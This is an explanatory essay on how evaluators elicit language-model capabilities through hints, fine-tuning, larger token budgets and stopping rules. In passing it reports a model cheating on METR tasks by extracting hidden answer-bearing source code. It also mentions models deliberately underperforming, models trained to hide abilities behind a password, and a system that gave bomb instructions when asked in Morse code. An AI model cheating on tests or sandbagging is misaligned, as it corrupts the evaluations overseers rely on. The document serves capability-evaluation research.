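| A hint about adding times, from the film problem | 32% | 31% |
| "Letters that belong together may not be next to each other" | 60% | 58% |
| "The answer to this series begins with R and K" | 60% | 30% |

The remark about the weather shows whether adding text changes the score regardless of what the text says. Evaluators should make it as long as the hint, because length alone may affect the score. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) reports that when models wrote hints for themselves, longer hints tended to go with smaller gains.

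The hint from the film problem is a control for whether any hint makes the model work more carefully. It has to come from a problem that needs a different method, because otherwise it might help the model solve the problem being tested. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) describes eight levels of help for tutoring students, which an evaluator could adapt. The lowest level offers encouragement with no new content, so it could serve as another control. A higher level gives a worked example from a different problem, but the model may learn the method from that example.

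To interpret the hint about R and K, the evaluator needs to know how much information it gave this model. Someone with no idea of the first two letters would get 9.4 bits from it. But if the model already began its answer with R and K in half of its runs without help, the hint gives it only one bit. The 30 per cent of runs that were right without help all fell within that half, so 60 per cent of the runs that began with R and K were already right. The hint only ruled out the other runs, so the rise to 60 per cent shows no new ability. *HintEval* (2025), a toolkit for judging hints, includes checks for whether a hint leaks the answer, but a hint can reveal a lot without stating the answer.

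Of the two successful hints, the one about neighbouring letters still works on the new series, but the one about R and K does not. The hint about neighbouring letters therefore gave the model something it could use on other problems. This result doesn't show whether the model already knew how to follow two runs of letters, but the hint contains no instructions for continuing them, so the model must have got that from somewhere else.

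Asking the model how it reached its answer is a poor substitute for these controls. In *Unspoken Hints* (2025), correct hints raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on one reasoning test from about 41 to 82 per cent. But when the hints were in their simplest form, models often acknowledged them in less than 10 per cent of their answers.

A ladder of hints can also produce a success just by giving the model more attempts. Some developers use hints in training and take the first level that leads to a right answer as the minimum help the model needs. The *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes this method with five levels. If a model has a 20 per cent chance of success on every attempt and the hints do nothing, it will still succeed at least once in five attempts 67 per cent of the time.

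More help doesn't always improve a model's performance. *Hint Tuning* (2026) gave a model increasing amounts of a worked line of reasoning, and on 68 to 75 per cent of problems success did not rise steadily. Extra steps sometimes distracted the model, although some of the variation may have been chance. Evaluators should therefore test a model many times at each level of help, starting afresh each time, and report the success rate for each level. If a model succeeds in 70 per cent of runs with two hints but only 40 per cent with three, it would be misleading to say that it "needs three hints".

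## Does fine-tuning reveal an ability or build one?

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so clearing the prompt does not undo its effects. A model that starts solving problems after training on examples may have learned the method from them, as a child may from a lesson, or it may already have had the method and only learned to use it when asked.

One common argument is that a few examples can't teach a model much. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) discusses a model that matched OpenAI's o1-preview at reasoning after fine-tuning on just 1,000 examples. The paper argues that the "most natural explanation" is that the model already had the ability from pretraining, the long first stage of training on trillions of pieces of text. It adds that no later training can go beyond what pretraining provides.

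The number of examples is a poor measure of how much information they contain. A thousand copies of the same sum add almost nothing to the first, while a single example can include all the rules of an unfamiliar card game.

### Counting bits instead of examples

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose counting the useful information a model takes from its training examples. They start from the loss, which training reduces. The loss on an example is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the right answer. It is measured in bits, the same unit as the information in a hint. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 50 per cent, the loss is 1 bit, and at 87 per cent it is 0.2 bits.

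The model goes through the examples one at a time, and the researcher records the loss on each before the model trains on it. When training is over, the researcher measures the average loss on new examples of the same kind. Then:

excess description length = sum of the recorded losses − (number of examples × final loss on new examples)

The name comes from thinking of training as sending a message. Alice has the answers to all the training examples, while Bob has only the questions and an identical copy of her starting model. She sends the answers one at a time, and they both train their copies on each one. An answer takes few bits to send if the model gives it a high probability. The recorded losses add up to the length of the message, and by the end Bob has the same trained model as Alice. The final loss is the number of bits it would still take to send each new answer with that model.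 Subtracting that number from the total once for every answer sent leaves the bits that went into improving the model.

Suppose two models each train on 100 examples, and both go from a loss of 1.0 bit to 0.2. The first model's losses are 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, then 0.2 for each of the other 96 examples. These total 22 bits, and subtracting the final loss for all 100 examples (100 × 0.2 = 20 bits) leaves 2 bits. The second model's losses fall evenly over the 100 examples, averaging about 0.6. They total about 60 bits, and the same subtraction leaves about 40. Both models improved by the same amount, but the second absorbed about 20 times as much information.

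Donoway and colleagues treat a small total with a large improvement as a sign that fine-tuning elicited an ability the model already had, and a large total as a sign that it taught a new one. A small total is not enough to show elicitation, because a model that learns nothing has a total of zero.

### When one example is enough

A model can improve a great deal from 2 or 3 bits of information if it only has to learn which of its abilities to use. Donoway and colleagues point out that "What is 2 + 2?" could call for "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem". A model that can already give all three kinds of answer only needs to learn which kind the task requires.

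In their simplified version, a learner considers several rules equally likely, and the first example eliminates all but the correct one. If there are eight rules and each predicts a different answer, the learner gives the right answer a probability of one in eight, so its loss on the first example is 3 bits. The learner then knows the rule and makes no more mistakes, so the total loss stays at 3 bits however many examples follow.

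Donoway and colleagues also say that such an example may contribute only 1 bit if the answer is yes or no, while still picking out one rule from many, but that can't be right for the learner they describe. If only one of the eight rules predicts "yes", the learner gives "yes" a probability of one in eight, so that answer also carries 3 bits. A yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit on average, but an unexpected one can carry more. Identifying one of eight rules takes this learner 3 bits in total, whether from one example or several.

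### Random labels and answer formats

Suppose someone labels 100 texts "positive" or "negative" by tossing a coin. The best a model can do is give each label a probability of 50 per cent, for a loss of 1 bit per text. The recorded losses total about 100 bits and the final loss on new texts is still 1 bit each, so the excess description length is about zero. After several passes through the texts, the model may have memorised every label. This does not raise the excess description length, because the recorded losses come from before the model saw each answer and the final loss comes from new texts. If memorising makes the model overconfident about new texts, the excess description length can even be negative.

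The measure therefore detects a supplied answer, much as a transfer task does. It is worse at separating an ability from the way a model has to express it. Suppose a model must answer multiplication problems in the form "The answer is 391". The words "The answer is" take 6 bits to encode in the first example, 3 in the second, 1 in the third and none after that. The number takes 4 bits throughout, because the model isn't getting any better at multiplication. The excess description length is 10 bits, all from the wording.

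Donoway and colleagues call this format learning. They recommend either teaching the format separately beforehand or scoring only the part of the answer that depends on the ability, which gives a total of zero here. Accuracy can mislead in the same way. If an automatic marker accepts only answers that begin "The answer is", the accuracy of a model that could already work out the products will jump as soon as it learns those words.

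### What the experiments found

Donoway and colleagues also expect teaching and elicitation to differ in how the total bits absorbed change with the number of training examples. In another simplified case, a task has ten separate parts and each example teaches one of them, chosen at random. After a few examples, the model still fails on most new problems because they need parts it hasn't been taught. The bits absorbed per example rise as the examples cover more parts, peak at about 18 examples, and then fall as further examples repeat parts already taught. When fine-tuning only elicits an ability, the bits per example should fall from the start.

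According to Donoway and colleagues, companion experiments found both patterns in models with 1 to 14 billion weights, on arithmetic and reasoning tasks. Randomly shuffling the labels brought the total close to zero. *Bits That Count* applies the same measure to a wider range of tasks, including reading comprehension and science questions. In many cases, a few bits from a single example brought out a large part of a model's best performance.

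In the most informative experiment, the researchers first taught a model a skill the task required, such as multiplication written with an operator sign. This cut the information it needed for the task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and the pattern changed from the one for teaching to the one for elicitation. Because the researchers had taught the skill themselves, we know the model had it, so the result is good evidence that having an ability reduces the information needed. It doesn't show that a model that needs little information always had the ability already.

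The two patterns may also be less distinct than they look. Suppose the two models from the 100-example case each make one pass through training sets of different sizes. These are the bits they absorb per example:

| Training examples | Model that learns in 4 examples | Model that learns in 100 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 50 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
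| 100 | 0.02 | 0.40 |

Both columns rise until the model has finished learning. The two models here differ only in how fast they learn, but a researcher whose smallest training set had ten examples would see only a fall for the first model and only a rise for the second, and might conclude that they had learned in different ways.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* limits the number of weights that training can change. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to half of the improvement that full fine-tuning produced, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95 per cent. If each weight takes 32 bits, 100 weights can hold at most 3,200 bits, about as much as 400 characters of plain text. Almost everything else the model used must already have been in its other weights, although 400 characters is enough to state a simple new rule.

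### New rules that cost little

Suppose an evaluator again assigns five labels to five topics at random after a model's pretraining, and this time fine-tunes the model on the assignment. A learner that considers all 120 assignments equally likely needs only about 7 bits to identify the right one, far fewer than the slow learner's 40. But the model cannot have known the assignment before fine-tuning, so the low total shows only that the new rule was simple.

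The total can also be low when a model has learned to solve an entirely new type of problem, if that type is rare. If a skill saves 1 bit on each problem that requires it, but only five problems in 100 do, the average loss falls by just 0.05 bits.

Excess description length also depends on how the model is trained. Suppose a researcher retrains the fast learner with much smaller weight updates, so that its loss takes 40 examples instead of four to fall to 0.2. Its excess description length rises from 2 bits to about 16, although it started with the same abilities and reached the same final loss. Donoway and colleagues accept this dependence, since some training methods do extract information more efficiently, and advise researchers to keep the method fixed when they compare models. This works for comparisons, but an evaluator who wants to know whether one model already had an ability has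 no obviously correct method to use, and an inefficient method can make it seem that the model learned the ability during fine-tuning.

For some purposes, whether a model already had an ability matters less than how little it takes to bring it out. Donoway and colleagues note that people with little data or computing power may be able to elicit a latent ability. Such people may also be able to teach a model a new ability if doing so takes only 7 bits.

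### Giving every model the same training first

Fine-tuning also matters when researchers compare models, because developers include different amounts of test-like material in training. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish this practice from training on the test questions themselves. They don't consider it malpractice, but it gives some models an advantage, as coaching does for pupils.

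One proposal is to fine-tune every model on the same task-relevant data before testing it. Suppose model A scores 70 per cent on a law test and model B scores 55. A's developer had trained it on thousands of similar questions, while B's developer had used hardly any. After both models are fine-tuned on the same 1,000 questions, A scores 74 per cent and B scores 80. B scored lower at first partly because it had little training on the task.

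Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argue that unequal preparation of this kind may explain why some families of models seem better than others. They also studied emergence, in which an ability seems to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size. Most cases disappeared when all the models were first given the same training.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied this approach to 61 models and 24 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. They measured how well the benchmarks agreed about which models were better using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of models that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. When they tested the models as released, τ averaged 0.52, so two benchmarks agreed on about 76 per cent of pairs on average. When they gave the models the same training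 before testing, τ rose to 0.76, or agreement on about 88 per cent of pairs. A single number for each model was then almost enough to reproduce its scores on every benchmark.

Zhang and colleagues call what they measure "model potential", a phrase close to the "learning potential" of dynamic assessment. But it has the same limits as any score after help. B's rise from 55 to 80 per cent, for example, could come from learning the format of the questions or from learning law. Agreement between benchmarks is evidence that they are reliable, but not that they are valid. If fine-tuning brought every benchmark closer to measuring one general quality, such as how quickly a model learns from examples, the benchmarks would agree more but could miss real differences in particular skills. Zhang and colleagues recommend testing models directly to find out how they perform as released.

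A model's performance after fine-tuning also depends on the choice of training data. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned a small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four collections. Its accuracy on one mathematics test varied by more than 16 per cent depending on the collection. Even a benchmark's own training data may be unsuitable. The training data for MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, consists largely of reading comprehension.

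Wang and Heckel therefore designed a preparation that needs almost no training data. A model first trains on one solved problem, from which it can learn the format. It then attempts the test questions repeatedly without seeing the answers, and the training rewards whichever answer it gives most often to each question. Suppose a model gets a question right in 40 per cent of its attempts and spreads the rest over many wrong answers. Rewarding the most common answer should make it right nearly every time. If it instead gave the same wrong answer in half of its attempts, this training would make it worse.

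Apart from the single solved problem, nobody tells the model what is correct. Improvement after this preparation is therefore much better evidence of an existing ability than improvement after 1,000 worked solutions. The evidence isn't conclusive, because what the model practises on one question may help it solve another. Practising on the test questions might also have inflated the scores, but when Wang and Heckel prepared models on half of the questions in a test and tested them on the other half, the results were nearly the same.

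Wang and Heckel gave the same preparation to a base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and to versions that other developers had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. In published results, the fine-tuned versions led the base model by an average of 27 per cent. After the preparation, that lead almost disappeared. Some of the original lead may have come from differences in testing, since the scores came from several papers. But the base model beat several of the fine-tuned versions after the preparation, which suggests that much of their training had taught them little reasoning that the base model couldn't already do.

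One kind of fine-tuned model kept its advantage. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had trained these models on the output of a stronger model. Wang and Heckel suggest that such training can improve reasoning, not just familiarity with the task. If they are right, *Continually self-improving AI* is too sweeping when it includes this training among the methods that cannot go beyond pretraining.

### Models built with a known hidden skill

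Researchers can test methods for bringing out abilities on models whose abilities they already know. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained models to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to bring out those abilities without it. They report in their summary that fine-tuning was the most effective method and that worked examples in the prompt had moderate success. Because the researchers knew the models had the abilities, they could attribute each failure to the method.

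To test whether a method can distinguish revealing an ability from building one, researchers also need models without the hidden ability. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, used such controls to study unwanted behaviours, such as ignoring flaws in a user's reasoning. They built models that showed a behaviour only in certain situations, then trained each model and its control on examples that openly showed it. When only a small share of the weights could change, the models with the hidden behaviour usually came to show it more strongly than the controls did, but the controls caught up when too many weights could change.

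More thorough training can therefore erase the difference a researcher is looking for. Slow learning doesn't prove that a behaviour was absent. When Kane and colleagues let only 5 per cent of a model's weights change, it struggled to learn to leave tasks unfinished openly, even though it had been built to leave them unfinished. Their results concern how readily models do something the controls could also do, so they may not apply to skills a control lacks.

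A similar test of excess description length would need a third kind of model, one that learns an easy new skill. Suppose a model with a hidden skill absorbs 3 bits during fine-tuning, a model that never had the skill absorbs 45, and a model learning an easy new skill absorbs 4. A researcher who measures 3 or 4 bits in an unfamiliar model then can't tell whether fine-tuning revealed a hidden skill or taught an easy one. Skills that researchers have hidden on purpose may also be unusually easy to recover, because the model had fully learned them first, whereas a skill that pretraining left half-formed may need some teaching as well.

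## When has enough been tried to say that a model cannot do a task?

If a model still fails after several prompts and a round of fine-tuning, the evaluator must judge whether that help was good enough for the failure to be evidence that the model cannot do the task. Schools using response to intervention have to make the same judgment about students. The failure counts as evidence only if the request was clear, the model had the tools and computing power it needed, and the evaluator tried any training that future users could also try.

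### A larger budget for the same problems

Evaluators usually limit how many tokens (pieces of text) a model may read and write while working on a problem. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 far more tokens than published tests normally allow, and let them submit answers repeatedly. On 12 problems from FrontierMath, a collection of expert-level mathematics, success rates were on average 11.7 percentage points higher at 10 million tokens than at the usual 1 million.

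Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, rose by about as much, though the limit increased far more. Three other benchmarks gained little. The last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two limits:

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
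| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench gained little in total because its limit rose by only about a third. Its scores were still climbing when the tokens ran out.

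The FrontierMath gain was almost as large in the half of the runs where models weren't told whether each answer was right (11.4 points) as in the half where they were (11.9). The gain therefore can't be explained by this feedback, which could have helped models rule out wrong answers. But a run counted as a success if any of its answers was right, so extra tokens also allowed extra guesses. The average is also imprecise, because there were only 12 problems and results differed greatly between models.

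### Why failures don't prove inability

Suppose a model fails a task in all 300 runs with the same prompt. If its true success rate with that prompt were 1 per cent, it would have only about a 5 per cent chance of failing every run, so the true rate is probably below 1 per cent. But these runs are very weak evidence about whether the model would succeed with a different prompt.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-building instructions when people asked in Morse code. Nobody discovered this until after the system's release, and testers could have collected thousands of refusals in plain English without finding it. The document concludes that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out" a particular harmful capability.

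There will always be prompts, tools and training methods that nobody has tried. We can sometimes establish inability without testing. For example, a model with no tools can only guess the result of a coin toss made after its training. But we have no such argument for most tasks that interest evaluators.

A score that has stopped rising doesn't prove that a model can't do a task either. On HealthBench, longer runs barely improved scores. But when McFadyen and colleagues divided the same budget among ten attempts and counted a task as passed if any attempt passed, the average pass rate rose from 50 to 78 per cent. Some of that rise may be luck, because the best of ten attempts will usually beat a single one. Still, an evaluator who had only tried longer runs might have concluded that more computing could not help.

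*Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities that leaves out how the evaluator elicited them is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". An evaluator can instead make a bounded claim that states the methods and compute used, such as "This model solved none of these 12 problems in 300 runs each, with a programming tool, the three prompts listed and up to 10 million tokens per run." If someone later succeeded with a fourth prompt, that would disprove "the model cannot solve these problems" but not the bounded claim.

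### What evaluators require and disclose

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do, reviewed the safety policies of 12 AI developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Seven of the policies include commitments on elicitation, and several of these base the required effort on what someone misusing the model could manage. Anthropic's policy, in the version METR quotes, required researchers to show that they could not get sufficiently useful results even with resources comparable to those of realistic attackers. Microsoft's policy sets a similar standard. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI instead asks for "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation".

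OpenAI's policy treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in use. Amazon says its evaluations determine the "outer bounds" of its models' critical capabilities, though testing cannot establish these. Some policies also allow for results going out of date. Anthropic's policy called for a new assessment once six months' worth of new elicitation methods had accumulated, even if the model had not changed.

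None of the passages on elicitation that METR quotes gives a number of prompts, tokens or hours, so two developers could follow the same policy with very different amounts of work. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that regulators should require developers to state and justify their assumption that elicitation was adequate. They think developers cannot yet justify many such assumptions well.

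AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a checklist for its staff, who should establish a baseline, run a pilot study, fix obvious failures and try every prompting technique that might help. They also report methods that did not work, so that colleagues don't repeat them. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as training with five to twenty times more computing power would have.

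METR's reports on individual models give more detail about what it tried. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes. METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget up to then, and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. It also tried other scaffolds, the programs that give a model its tools and manage its text. With OpenAI's own Codex scaffold, the estimate fell below an hour, although METR could not use exactly the same tasks. An evaluator who had tried only that scaffold might have reported a time horizon less than half as long.

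METR also relied on OpenAI's assurance that it had shared any elicitation technique known to improve performance drastically. METR published the assurance and noted that it had not verified it. Outside evaluators often have to rely on such statements because the developer knows the model better than they do.

Sometimes an evaluator cannot give a reliable figure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. A run in which a model cheats doesn't show whether it could have solved the task properly.

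### Four explanations for a failure

Suppose an evaluator gives a model a file of 200 invoices and asks which one the company paid twice. The automatic marker rejects the model's answer. The table lists four possible explanations and what would support each:

| Explanation | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| The skill is missing | The model still fails after the evaluator has dealt with the other three explanations, and fails more often on harder files |
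| It misunderstood the task | Its answer fits another question, such as which supplier received two payments, and a definition of "paid twice" corrects it |
| The format got in the way | It found invoice 417 but wrote "no. 0417", which the marker did not recognise |
| It did not apply a skill it has | It stopped after 20 invoices with most of its tokens unused, but finds double payments when it prepares the company's accounts |

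In guidelines for evaluators, METR (2024) recommended reading failed runs and correcting "spurious" failures, such as formatting errors, refusals and giving up with plenty of budget left. It suggested that an attentive person without specialist knowledge should be able to spot these failures in a model's behaviour, and that the failures should recur in the same direction. "Real" failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult concept, have no obvious fix. METR called its recommendations informed guesses and had not tested whether the two kinds of failure differ in the ways it expected.

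Removing flawed tasks can change a result noticeably. When METR read through failed runs of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it found seven problematic tasks, some of them ambiguous or dependent on something the agent didn't have. Without those tasks, the estimated time horizon rose from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR warned that this procedure is biased because it examined only failures. A flawed task that the model happened to pass would have stayed in the test.

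It is often hard to tell whether a model lacks a skill or has it but did not apply it. In the FrontierMath runs with feedback, 65 per cent ended in a correct answer and 5 per cent ran out of tokens. The other 30 per cent ended because the model had submitted essentially the same answer at least three times in a row, despite feedback that it was wrong. In those runs, the model may have had no other method or may not have used one it had.

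The distinction between a missing skill and an unused one matters for judging alignment, which concerns whether a model does what its developers and users intend. Suppose two models each leave a mistake in accounts they have prepared. The first also misses such mistakes in other people's accounts, while the second finds them easily. The first needs to get better at finding mistakes, whereas the second needs training to check its own work. If a developer considers a model safe because it failed at something dangerous, an unused skill should worry them more than a missing one, since a user's ordinary request might bring it out. Models may also underperform deliberately, and evaluators cannot assume that better prompts will reveal this.

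A pupil who doesn't try can get the same mark as one who doesn't know the material. If the offer of a prize raises the pupil's score from 20 to 80 per cent on new questions, the pupil probably knew most of the material already, because the offer didn't teach any of it. An evaluator can similarly add "check your answer before submitting it" to a model's prompt. But a pupil may not try because of boredom, tiredness or dislike of the subject, and we can ask the pupil about it. A model may stop early because its training rewarded short answers, and its explanation may not be accurate. An evaluator can also train a model to persist, which has no close equivalent for a pupil. This training should use unrelated tasks, because otherwise it may also teach the skill being tested.

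### A rule for stopping

METR's guidelines included a rule for when to stop. Evaluators work on a set of practice tasks until they have fixed all the spurious failures and dealt with every other major type. If new causes of failure keep appearing, they may stop after dealing with the five most important. They then state that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and ideally another team tries to prove them wrong. The second team is a good safeguard, but the evaluators still have to decide what counts as "easy" and "dramatically".

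McFadyen and colleagues treat a score as having levelled off if, over the last doubling of the token budget, it grows at a rate of less than 1 point per tenfold increase in the budget, or about 0.3 points for the doubling. This criterion is hard to apply to small tests. Each FrontierMath curve is based on 60 runs, so a single success in the second half of the budget adds 1.7 points, enough for the score to count as still rising.

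A practical rule could combine the two approaches. Before testing, the evaluator lists the kinds of help to try and sets the smallest gain worth pursuing and the most they will spend. They then add help one step at a time, recording the cost and the success rate. They stop when they have tried every kind of help on the list and the last two steps, each using a different kind, have both added less than the smallest gain worth pursuing.

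Suppose a company needs a model that finds the double payment in at least 90 per cent of files. The evaluator tests it on 1,000 files, five times each at every step, and sets the smallest worthwhile gain at 2 points. With 5,000 runs per step, chance alone will rarely produce a difference that large. Each step keeps the help from earlier steps. These are the invented results:

| Step | What the evaluator adds | Cost per answer | Success rate | Gain (points) |
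|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing beyond the plain request | $0.10 | 12% | – |
| 2 | A marker that accepts any format | $0.10 | 21% | 9 |
| 3 | A definition of "paid twice" | $0.10 | 33% | 12 |
| 4 | "Check every invoice before answering" | $0.40 | 46% | 13 |
| 5 | A spreadsheet program | $0.60 | 58% | 12 |
| 6 | Ten times as many tokens | $5 | 59% | 1 |
| 7 | Fine-tuning on 500 other files | $6 | 70% | 11 |
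| 8 | Fine-tuning on 5,000 other files | $9 | 71% | 1 |
| 9 | Five attempts, from which the model picks one answer | $45 | 72% | 1 |

The evaluator stops after step 9 and reports that the model reached 72 per cent on these files with the listed methods, at up to $45 per answer, and that the last two steps added 1 point each. Stopping at the first small gain would have missed the 11 points from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may have built part of the skill, but a company that can train the model itself needs to know the result either way. Unlike some hints, none of the steps reveals anything about the answer for a particular file.

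The evaluator should publish the whole table, because readers have different budgets. A company that can spend only $1 per answer should expect 58 per cent, not 72. McFadyen and colleagues also recommend reporting results across a range of budgets. For dangerous abilities, low-budget results suggest what people with few resources could do, and high-budget results suggest what a well-funded group could do.

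The size of the gain an evaluator can ignore depends on how much harm a wrong conclusion could do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* addresses severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For a task that could contribute to such harm, even a rise in the success rate from 0 to 1 per cent may matter, because someone who can try 100 times and recognise a success would then have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

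The rule also needs an addition for tasks that the model always fails. A score that stays at zero satisfies the rule as soon as the evaluator reaches the end of the list, even if the help is bringing the model closer to success. The evaluator should therefore test easier versions of the task at every step, and keep going if those scores are still rising.
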